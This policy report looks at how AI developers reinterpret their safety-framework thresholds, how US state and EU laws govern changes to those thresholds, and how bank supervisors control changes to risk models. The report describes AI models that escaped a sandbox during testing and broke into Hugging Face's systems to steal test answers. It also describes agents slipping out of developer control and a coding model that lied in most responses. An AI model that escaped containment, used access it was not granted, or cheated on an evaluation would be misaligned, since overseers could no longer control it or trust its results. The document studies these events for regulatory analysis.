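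The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

### Whether a model had reached "Critical"

The question of autonomy came up again on July 20, when OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. The next day it disclosed a more serious incident. During a cybersecurity test, two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, to steal the test's answers.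 One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released and rated High, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- Working "without human intervention", it can produce zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
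- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several critics said the incident appeared to meet this definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said "a plain reading" supported this view because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. He conceded that the words "of all severity levels" were open to dispute, since they might require more severe flaws than the models had used.

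The first route requires success against "many" critical systems, so a single incident is weak evidence for it. The second route fits better, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But it requires a "novel" strategy and "hardened" targets, and the framework's definition doesn't say how to measure either.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not name the unreleased model also involved in the incident, so outsiders could not be sure whether the assessment covered it.

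In the same announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had played no part in the incident. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that the model met the definition. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits. Because the training data might have included some of that test's content, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts then found that Astra could produce working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

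OpenAI seems to have read the definition fairly broadly here. Its published examples do not obviously amount to "many" critical systems or "all severity levels". It also loosened "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step" when summarising the threshold, although it gave the full definition further down. This reading made the category easier to reach, so OpenAI's readings have not all favoured fewer safeguards.

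If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards, a duty that needs interpreting too. After its two-week training pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, four days before it announced the rating, it restarted the large run it had held back. Whether this counts as a halt depends on when the duty began (on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out the rating, or once it had reached a firm conclusion), how much work "development" covers, and when OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that update might have answered some of these questions.

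The July incident also revived the February complaint. Johnston argued that a model able to hack another company over several days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, and OpenAI could argue that a test is not the "large-scale internal deployment" the clause covers. But it showed that the danger described in the framework was real. OpenAI has since required monitoring for misaligned behaviour in its internal training and tests as well as in its products.

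### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

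On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two legal grounds on its first page: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct harming a community or a considerable number of people.

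On its face, the lawsuit is not an action for breaking SB 53's rules on safety frameworks. The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, and accounts of the two claims do not list it as a separate ground. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards that it applies to its public products, and missed signs that its agents (running copies of a model that can act on their own) had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says that about 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had told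 the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those reports do not establish that the incidents were cyberattacks.

As reported, neither claim depends on whether a model was High or Critical, so a court could decide the whole case without saying who was right about the ratings. The claim about misleading statements comes closest to that question, since it concerns whether OpenAI's public assurances matched its practice.

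Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named companies would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court could count violations very differently, for example by treating misleading statements as separate violations, and the court orders and repayments could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

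OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had responded by strengthening its safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports. Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

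No court has tested any of these allegations. On November 22, Bonta repeated the main ones in his weekly newsletter. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered the newsletter the next day and reported no further step in the case.

### Changing a category without editing it

Another developer, xAI, also avoided a commitment by arguing that it did not cover a particular model. According to Gallagher, xAI adopted a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test in August 2025, and a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

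Google gave a less clear answer in February 2026, after its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The company first replied that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

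Developers have a strong incentive to interpret commitments in this way. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

If OpenAI had added the words "when the model also has long-range autonomy" to its framework in February, it would have changed the trigger for a safeguard, which is a material change under Zhu's test. It got the same result with a note near the end of a system card. A rule that covers only amendments would not apply to the note, and it would give developers a reason to write vague commitments that they could interpret later.

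Extending the rule to interpretations would be difficult, because applying a threshold written in words requires interpreting it. OpenAI had to decide what "many" and "hardened" meant before it could rate Astra, and a regulator that reviewed every such decision would in effect be rating the models itself. A narrower rule could cover only interpretations that remove a safeguard the text appears to require. It would cover the February note but not the broad reading that made Astra Critical.

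## What must developers report today when they change a threshold or rating?

California and the European Union already regulate changes to safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will do so from 2027 and 2028 respectively. All four let a developer make a change first and explain it afterwards. They differ in how long the developer can wait and in whether it must send the explanation to a regulator or only publish it on a website. The duty in the state laws applies to changes to the framework, so it may not cover a pass mark that the developer recorded in another document.

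### California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only large developers, those whose revenue combined with that of affiliated companies exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies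 safeguards, but the company chooses the thresholds.

If a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", so the developer first judges whether a change qualifies. Anthropic, for example, reported no significant change of substance in version 3.1 of its policy, while Zhu counted five material changes. Zhu's test has no legal force. A court would have to settle such a disagreement, and only the Attorney General can bring the case.

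The law is also unclear about whether a company must justify each material change or can give one statement for the whole revision, and it does not mention a changelog or a redline. A company that gave general reasons for a rewrite containing 86 material changes could argue that it had complied. The law does not specify which version binds the company between the change and its publication.

The duty applies only to the document that serves as a company's framework under the law. For OpenAI that is the Frontier Governance Framework, so if OpenAI changed a threshold only in its Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the 30-day rule did not apply. The law also defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly, as requiring a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human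 oversight, so a threshold for models that help human hackers might fall outside the law.

#### The invented model in California

In the invented example, the framework contains the rule that a model is High if it solves 60 of 100 tasks. The new model solved 63. If the developer deletes the eight leaked tasks and sells the model without monitoring, it breaks its own published rule unless it amends the framework. The developer can amend it on the day of release, and then has 30 days to publish the amended text and explain the deletion.

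But if the framework defines High only in words, as OpenAI's does, and the tasks and pass mark are in the system card, the developer can delete tasks, raise the pass mark to 65 or score the average attempt without triggering the 30-day rule. Redefining High or dropping the monitoring requirement would still trigger it.

The developer must in any case publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as this report. In it, large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The hypothetical developer would report that its model solved 55 of 92, but the law does not expressly require it to add that the model had solved 63 of the original 100. If it rescored the model after release, it would not have to publish a new report unless it also released a substantially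 modified version.

Large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives reports of AI safety incidents. The summaries cover only a developer's internal use of its models and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements during negotiations and made the summaries confidential. The law gives the agency no power to reject a developer's method.

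#### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. These rules apply wherever a developer publishes a rating. The invented developer's claim that its model scored 59.8%, below the High threshold, would be true, but a court might still find it misleading if the developer had left out the eight deletions and the original score.

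SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. If the developer had gone looking for convenient tasks to delete, its statement would not be in good faith. A developer that sincerely believed the tasks had leaked might still have been unreasonable if it had checked only the tasks its model solved. The ban therefore gives developers a reason to explain a change of method in the system card, although it sets no deadline and works only if someone discovers the omission.

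### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to a law firm's comparison, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed on March 27, 2026 replaced much of the original act with California's provisions and removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the 30-day rule almost word for word, again without defining "material". The requirements for model reports and the ban on misleading statements are also the same, so the invented developer would again have a month to explain its deletions.

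In California a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, read the New York act as requiring more detail. If the required detail included pass marks and scoring rules, a developer could not change them without modifying its framework.

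#### Could New York's regulator require notice or approval?

New York has also given its regulator a general power to make rules to implement the act. Cooley notes that California's agency lacks this power. New York's regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office.

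This power seems broad enough to require stricter notice after a change. For example, DIGIT could require developers to send it every revised framework, with a redline and results under both the old and new methods.

DIGIT's power to require notice before a change is less certain. A duty to report a planned change two weeks ahead is still a reporting duty, and the act does not limit such duties to past events. But a developer could object that the legislature had already set a deadline of 30 days after the change. DIGIT could reply that this deadline applies to publication, not to confidential reports to the office.

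DIGIT probably cannot require prior approval without a new statute. Authority to collect reports does not normally include authority to block what they describe, and the legislature had just removed the act's restriction on releasing models. Its stated aim was "to create more transparency".

The act's registration system might also provide prior notice. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew when the reported information materially changes. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the companion bill with the same text, lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office".

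If DIGIT demanded current thresholds and risk categories, a developer that changed one would have to renew its statement to keep operating lawfully in the state. A court might decide that the office can only ask for information similar to the items the act lists. Even if DIGIT can ask for thresholds and risk categories, the act gives it no express power to refuse a complete statement because it objects to a threshold, so the developer would have to notify the office of a change but wouldn't need its approval.

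#### What DIGIT will receive

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), current guidance requires developers to send DIGIT summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a developer reassessed an internally used model on January 2, DIGIT might not receive the summary until April 30, almost four months later. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can choose its own. New York therefore requires approval only for changes to reporting dates.

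The state has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks companies submit. Its reviewers could notice a weaker threshold and ask about it, but a developer would not have to wait for them to finish before applying the change.

#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard. In Illinois, the framework duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the act takes effect. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, contains the same 30-day rule, leaves "material" undefined, and adds an annual outside audit.

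The Illinois text also requires developers to provide machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments and results, to help others verify claims about models. If the invented developer included the number of tasks in its summary, software could detect that the total had dropped from 100 to 92. But the text does not specify that level of detail, so a developer might report only a percentage.

### The European Union

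The EU's rules cover more models than the state laws do because their limit is lower. Kodama and Chen give it as 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the state figure. The AI Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. The procedure for revising a threshold is not in the act but in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. Developers can sign this chapter as a way of showing that they comply with the act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done so. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

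A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed and gives a version number and date. Within five business days of confirming the update, it must give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The changelog requirement applies to any update, so a developer cannot avoid it by deciding that a change is immaterial. Zhu's findings suggest that such a changelog may omit a good deal, but the AI Office can compare the new framework with its copy of the old one.

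Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report contains their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, so the AI Office receives information about a rating even when the pass mark is not in the framework. If the invented developer confirmed its new 92-task rule and released the model on the same Monday, it would have to submit the Model Report that day and the revised framework by the following Monday, but it would not have to delay the release.

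After release, a signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. This trigger covers findings that a model is riskier than reported better than findings that it is safer. A developer that discovered after release that test tasks had leaked could argue that its model was less capable than it had seemed, so its reasons for accepting the risks were as strong as before. The AI Office might then learn of the new score only from the next regular update, which the Code generally requires every six months for a company's most capable models. Updated reports also need a changelog, and the same five-day limit applies.

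The public may learn less under the Code than under the California law. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

#### Developers that have not signed the Code

The AI Act also binds developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Under Article 55 they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects these developers to explain how their measures meet the act's requirements, for example by comparing them with the measures in the Code. The Commission also warns in the guidelines that the AI Office may ask them for more information than it asks of signatories, including about modifications to their models.

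The Code's five-day limit does not apply to these developers directly. Meta would have to persuade the Commission that it handles revisions adequately, and a similar notice period would be an obvious way to do that. But the guidelines refer to modifications of models, and in the invented example only the test changes. Unless the AI Office asked about tests and thresholds, a non-signatory might not report such a change until it next had to account for its compliance.

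### No prior-approval rule found

A search of the California, New York and Illinois texts found no rule requiring a regulator's approval before a developer changes a threshold, test or risk category. The EU Code's update procedure does not require approval either. None of the four has a waiting period during which a regulator could object, so none currently reaches the level of prior notice. The search did not cover other jurisdictions, which may have stricter requirements.

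| Regime | Duty after a framework change | Latest explanation of the eight deletions, if the task list is in the framework | Level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish new version and justification if the change is material | 30 days | Later notice, to the public |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same, and DIGIT may add reporting duties | 30 days | Later notice, to the public |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Same as California | 30 days | Later notice, to the public |
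| EU, signatories of the Code | Give the AI Office the new version with a changelog | 5 business days after confirming the update | Later notice, to the regulator |
| EU, non-signatories | Show compliance by other adequate means | No fixed limit | Depends on what the Commission accepts |

The invented developer's system card may show the deletions earlier, and a careful developer would explain them there. If the task list is not in the framework, the deadlines in the table do not apply, and the change has almost no legal consequences in the three states as long as the developer's public statements are not misleading.

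### Pending proposals

New York legislators are already considering a successor to the RAISE Act. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would also introduce outside audits and daily fines, and require a senior officer to certify a company's filings. None of the reported provisions would require developers to give notice of framework changes or get approval for them.

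One of them could still make a revised threshold easier to judge by requiring developers to report every quarter on research carried out by AI. Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for that ability. If the reports used consistent measures, New York could follow the trend even when a company redefined the threshold.

A federal law could replace the state rules entirely. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The California and New York acts let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, but only once the state agency has adopted a regulation designating one. The 30-day rule on frameworks would still apply. The engrossed Illinois text is broader, because it treats a developer that meets a designated federal standard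 as complying with the whole act to that extent, even though the standard need only cover incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits. A developer might argue that it no longer had to explain framework changes in Illinois.

Federal proposals include a bill drafted by Anthropic and a Senate bill based on a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. A duty of care does not by itself require a developer to tell anyone about a new threshold. It would matter mainly after an accident, when a court could ask whether the developer had acted reasonably in removing a safeguard. If Congress pre-empted the state laws and enacted only a duty of care, none of the US laws discussed would require developers to report a changed threshold, and they would have to report only under EU rules.

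## How do bank supervisors control changes to reported risk figures?

Banking law requires a bank to get its supervisor's approval before making some changes to how it calculates risk. None of the AI laws described so far requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before changing a threshold or a test. Supervisors have let large banks calculate the riskiness of their own trades since the 1990s, and of their loans since the 2000s. The result affects how much capital a bank must hold, so a bank can save money by changing its calculation, much as a frontier developer can avoid a safeguard by changing its test. JPMorgan Chase did something close to this in 2012, as a US Senate inquiry documented in detail. The European Union now sorts changes to banks' credit-risk models into three tiers, which require prior approval, prior notice and later notice respectively.

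### Why a bank gains when its model reports less risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The basic international minimum is 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which is the total of its assets after regulators' rules weight each one by its risk. If a bank has lent €100 million to companies at a risk weight of 50%, the loans count as €50 million and the bank needs €4 million of capital for them. If a new model lowers the weight to 40%, the bank needs only €3.2 million for the same loans.

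For many banks, regulators set every risk weight. A fixed weight treats sound and shaky borrowers in the same class alike, while a bank with years of records on its customers can often tell them apart. Regulators let some banks use their own models so that capital would match the real risk more closely. This also gave those banks a reason to prefer models that produce lower risk figures, because a bank that needs less capital can lend more or return money to its shareholders.

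Banks usually measure trading risk with value at risk. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on five trading days in a hundred. Banks use the figure to set limits for their traders and publish it for investors. They also use a version with 99% confidence in calculating risk-weighted assets.

### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

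The main public account of the case is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chair, summarised its evidence on risk models in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs), a letter to three bank regulators.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders estimated that selling enough positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million, so the head of the office, Ina Drew, asked whether they could make the reduction without a "fire sale".

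Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the office's credit trading, proposed changing the calculation. In an email that December, he estimated that revising three models would cut risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion, while changing the positions would cut them by $2 billion. A presentation the next month put the portfolio's total at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under a model the office was developing. At the 8% minimum, the lower total would require about $1.55 billion less capital. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who supplied the lower estimate, later told the subcommittee it was "not realistic", because it depended on changes that the bank's central modelling team might not have accepted.

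#### The case for the new model

Hagan had been working on a new value-at-risk model since the summer of 2011, at Martin-Artajo's request. The new model was meant to give a lower figure, but there was also a respectable argument for it. Losses should exceed a 95% value-at-risk figure on about 12 of the 250 trading days in a year, and Hagan said that the bank's losses had not exceeded it once in the previous year. If the model were correct and each day were independent, that would happen less than once in 300,000 years.

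That is good evidence that the old model overstated risk in that year's markets, but much weaker evidence about 2012, when the portfolio was growing rapidly and its contents were changing. It also could not show that the replacement was better, since a model can understate risk as well as overstate it.

#### From the breach to the losses

In January 2012 the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit, and for four consecutive days it also pushed the whole bank over its limit. Instead of cutting positions, the office's staff pressed for quick approval of Hagan's model, which they expected to lower the figure by 44%. The bank's internal Model Review Group approved the model despite unanswered questions about how it worked and how the office would run it. The portfolio's reported value at risk fell by 50% on the day the model took effect, at the end of January.

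| Date in 2012 | What JPMorgan did | Effect on reported value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| January | Used the old model | Above the office's limit and the bank's |
| End of January | Adopted the new model | Down 50% on the first day |
| May | Restored the old model | Nearly doubled |
| September | Adopted a third model | Down about 20% |

Between January and March, the portfolio's notional value (the face value of its contracts) tripled from about $51 billion to $157 billion. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the larger portfolio would have breached both limits under the old model but caused no further breach under the new one. Drew halted the trading on March 23, but the existing positions kept losing money.

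The new model was also badly built. Staff typed trading data into spreadsheets by hand, which led to errors, and some formulas were wrong. JPMorgan's investigation found a formula that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when Hagan had meant it to divide by their average. This halved the measured changes. For a rise from 100 to 110, the formula gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. It is unclear how much of the 50% drop came from mistakes rather than the intended design. The forecast of 44% suggests that most of it was expected, but the forecast might have contained the same mistakes.

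In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's reported average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By December the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion, equal to about 45% of the bank's pre-tax earnings for the first nine months of the year.

Levin concluded that the new model had enabled the traders to buy billions of dollars of additional derivatives. The new model did remove a limit that should have stopped them, but they might have kept buying even under the old one. At the end of February, another of the bank's models estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion over a year, very close to the eventual loss. One of the office's senior risk managers dismissed that figure as "garbage". Managers might also have ignored the old model's figure, or raised the limit.

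#### Choosing a label to reduce capital

In March 2012 the office found a way to reduce its capital requirement without changing any model. JPMorgan calculated capital for its derivatives with two models, one for each of two trading books. Hagan proposed dividing the contracts between the books in whatever way gave the lowest total requirement, and described the split as "a matter of labeling for the capital calculations". Colleagues told Hagan not to put such proposals in writing, but the bank's analysts helped work out a favourable split.

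The bank let the office sort its contracts into books only once. After that, each contract had to stay in its book, although the office could still choose the cheaper book for new trades. This kind of restriction stops a company from reclassifying items each time the rules or the numbers change, but it does not stop the company from choosing the classification that suits it at the start.

#### Approval and disclosure

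JPMorgan's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), examined the bank's models after the losses. It found that JPMorgan "did not receive required regulatory approval" for one of the portfolio's value-at-risk calculations, which covered specific risk, the risk tied to individual companies rather than to the overall market. The bank was also using 40 value-at-risk models that its own Model Review Group had rejected. The group had never finished reviewing another model, which the investment office had used for several years, because the developers did not provide the documents it requested. The OCC made JPMorgan recalculate and increase its risk-weighted assets.

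The missing approval was for a figure used to calculate capital. The model the bank adopted in January was built for its internal limits and its reports to investors. The two were related, but the OCC's finding does not show that the January change itself needed a regulator's permission. Regulators can strictly control one version of a figure while the bank uses another to make decisions. OpenAI's two frameworks create a similar problem, because the document regulators monitor may not be the one the company uses to decide on safeguards.

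JPMorgan disclosed the model change on May 10, almost a month after announcing its first-quarter results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces rules on disclosure to investors, asked about the delay. According to a Bloomberg article quoted by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, the bank's former finance chief Douglas Braunstein replied that there had only been an "interim change". Because the bank had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report in May, it considered that there was "no model change within the meaning of" the disclosure rules.

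This may have been correct on a narrow reading, because the duty concerned what the bank put in its periodic filings. But investors who relied on the April figure saw about half the value at risk that the bank later reported for the same quarter. A developer could try the same argument under a 30-day rule like California's if it loosened its framework for a product launch and restored it three weeks later.

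In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and a month later another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator. Together the penalties came to roughly a sixth of the trading loss. They covered a range of failures, including poor oversight and inflated valuations of the derivatives, so it is unclear what the bank would have paid for the change of model alone.

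### The EU's three tiers

Under Article 143 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own credit-risk models and to make any material change to them. It must notify the supervisor of all other changes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) explains how to tell which changes are material and divides the rest into those a bank must report in advance and those it may report afterwards.

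The rules apply to "rating systems", the methods, data and procedures that a bank uses to grade one type of borrower, such as people with mortgages. The rules list specific changes and also set numerical tests based on how much a change would lower risk-weighted assets.

| Tier | Numerical test | When the change can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Lowers the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit by 1.5% or more, or those of the rating system by 15% or more | After the supervisor agrees |
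| Prior notice | Lowers those of the rating system by 5% or more | Two months after notice, unless the supervisor objects |
| Later notice | Any smaller reduction, or an increase | At once |

A change that passes the numerical tests can still need permission or prior notice if it is on one of the lists. The supervisor can stop a change in the prior-notice tier by reclassifying it as material. Even if the supervisor doesn't respond to the notice, it can still take action later.

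#### A worked example

Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit, of which €30 billion comes from its mortgage rating system. If the bank revises how it estimates mortgage losses, and the revision is not on the list of changes that always need permission, the tier depends on the new total of risk-weighted assets for mortgages.

| New mortgage total | Change in the rating system | Change in the whole bank | Tier | Minimum capital freed, at 8% |
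|---|---|---|---|---|
| €29.1 billion | −3% | −0.45% | Later notice, unless listed for prior notice | €72 million |
| €27.6 billion | −8% | −1.2% | Two months' notice | €192 million |
| €26.7 billion | −11% | −1.65% | Permission | €264 million |
| €25.2 billion | −16% | −2.4% | Permission | €384 million |

The third revision needs permission only because mortgages are a large part of this bank's business. If a much bigger bank made the same 11% cut in a rating system of the same size, it might only have to give notice.

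The bank must calculate the "before" and "after" totals for the same date and set of loans. This separates the effect of the new method from any real change in risk. If some borrowers had paid off their debts that month, the improvement would not count towards either figure. An AI developer could make the same comparison by scoring one set of a model's answers under both the old rule and the new one.

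The rules forbid splitting a material change into smaller ones, so a bank may not avoid the permission tier by reaching €25.2 billion in two steps of €2.4 billion each. If a bank is unsure which tier applies, it must choose the stricter one.

#### The 2026 revision

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, finished a revision of the European Commission's 2014 regulation in March 2026. The revision needs the Commission's endorsement and takes effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. In July 2026 the EU's legal database still listed the 2014 regulation as in force, as last amended in 2015.

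The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) would keep the three tiers and the numerical tests for changes to rating systems, but would shorten the list of changes that need permission regardless of size, keeping only those the EBA considers fundamental. One example is replacing a simple formula with a neural network, which would make the model harder to explain and challenge. Another is a significant change to which borrowers count as being in default. Borrowers normally count as being in default once they are more than 90 days late on a significant payment.

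Many other changes would move down a tier or two. For example, the 2014 regulation requires permission when a bank changes its method of assigning loans to broad classes such as retail or corporate lending. Under the draft, notice after the change would usually be enough. The EBA reasons that such a change affects the rating systems only indirectly, and that any resulting change to a rating system would itself be assigned to a tier.

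The draft treats some changes differently depending on their direction. Banks have internal validation teams that test whether the models work. A bank would have to notify the supervisor two months before removing one of the main tests or lowering its pass mark if this made the verdict clearly more lenient, but it could make the tests stricter and report that afterwards. Changing these tests is the closest equivalent in these rules to an AI developer changing its own pass mark. The draft would not require permission to relax a test, whereas the 2014 rules require permission for changes to validation.

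The draft also leaves some important judgements to the banks. To decide whether a new definition of default is a significant change, a bank divides the number of loans whose status would change by the number of defaults before the change. If it had 1,000 defaults and the new definition reclassified 60 loans, the ratio would be 6%. The bank itself sets the level at which the ratio becomes significant, so a bank that had chosen 10% would not need permission on this ground. The bank has to report its policy on such matters to the supervisor, who can challenge it.

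Another gap is that the EBA would apply the 1.5% test separately to each rating system a change affects. Suppose a bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets changed how it values collateral, and this removed €2.5 billion from each of four rating systems. Each reduction would be 1.25% of the bank's total, below the limit, although together they would be 5%. If each system started with €30 billion, the change would not trigger the 15% test either, and the bank could make it after giving two months' notice. The EBA accepted this approach because it is simpler for banks and because a change might matter much more in one system than in another.

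### Delays and workload

The EBA is proposing to relax the rules mainly because supervisors have too many changes to review. It found that requests for permission had come to determine what supervisors worked on, leaving them less time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. Reviews had also caused "undue delays" and left banks unsure when they could start using a new model. In the public consultation, banks and industry groups said approval had sometimes taken several years under the euro area's joint supervision system, which the European Central Bank leads.

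The EBA acknowledges that the approval process has delayed fixes for known deficiencies, so banks have kept using models that they or their supervisors knew to be faulty. Even corrections that a supervisor has ordered must go through the tiered approval process. The EBA refused to exempt these corrections, arguing that the tier should depend on what a change does, regardless of who requested it.

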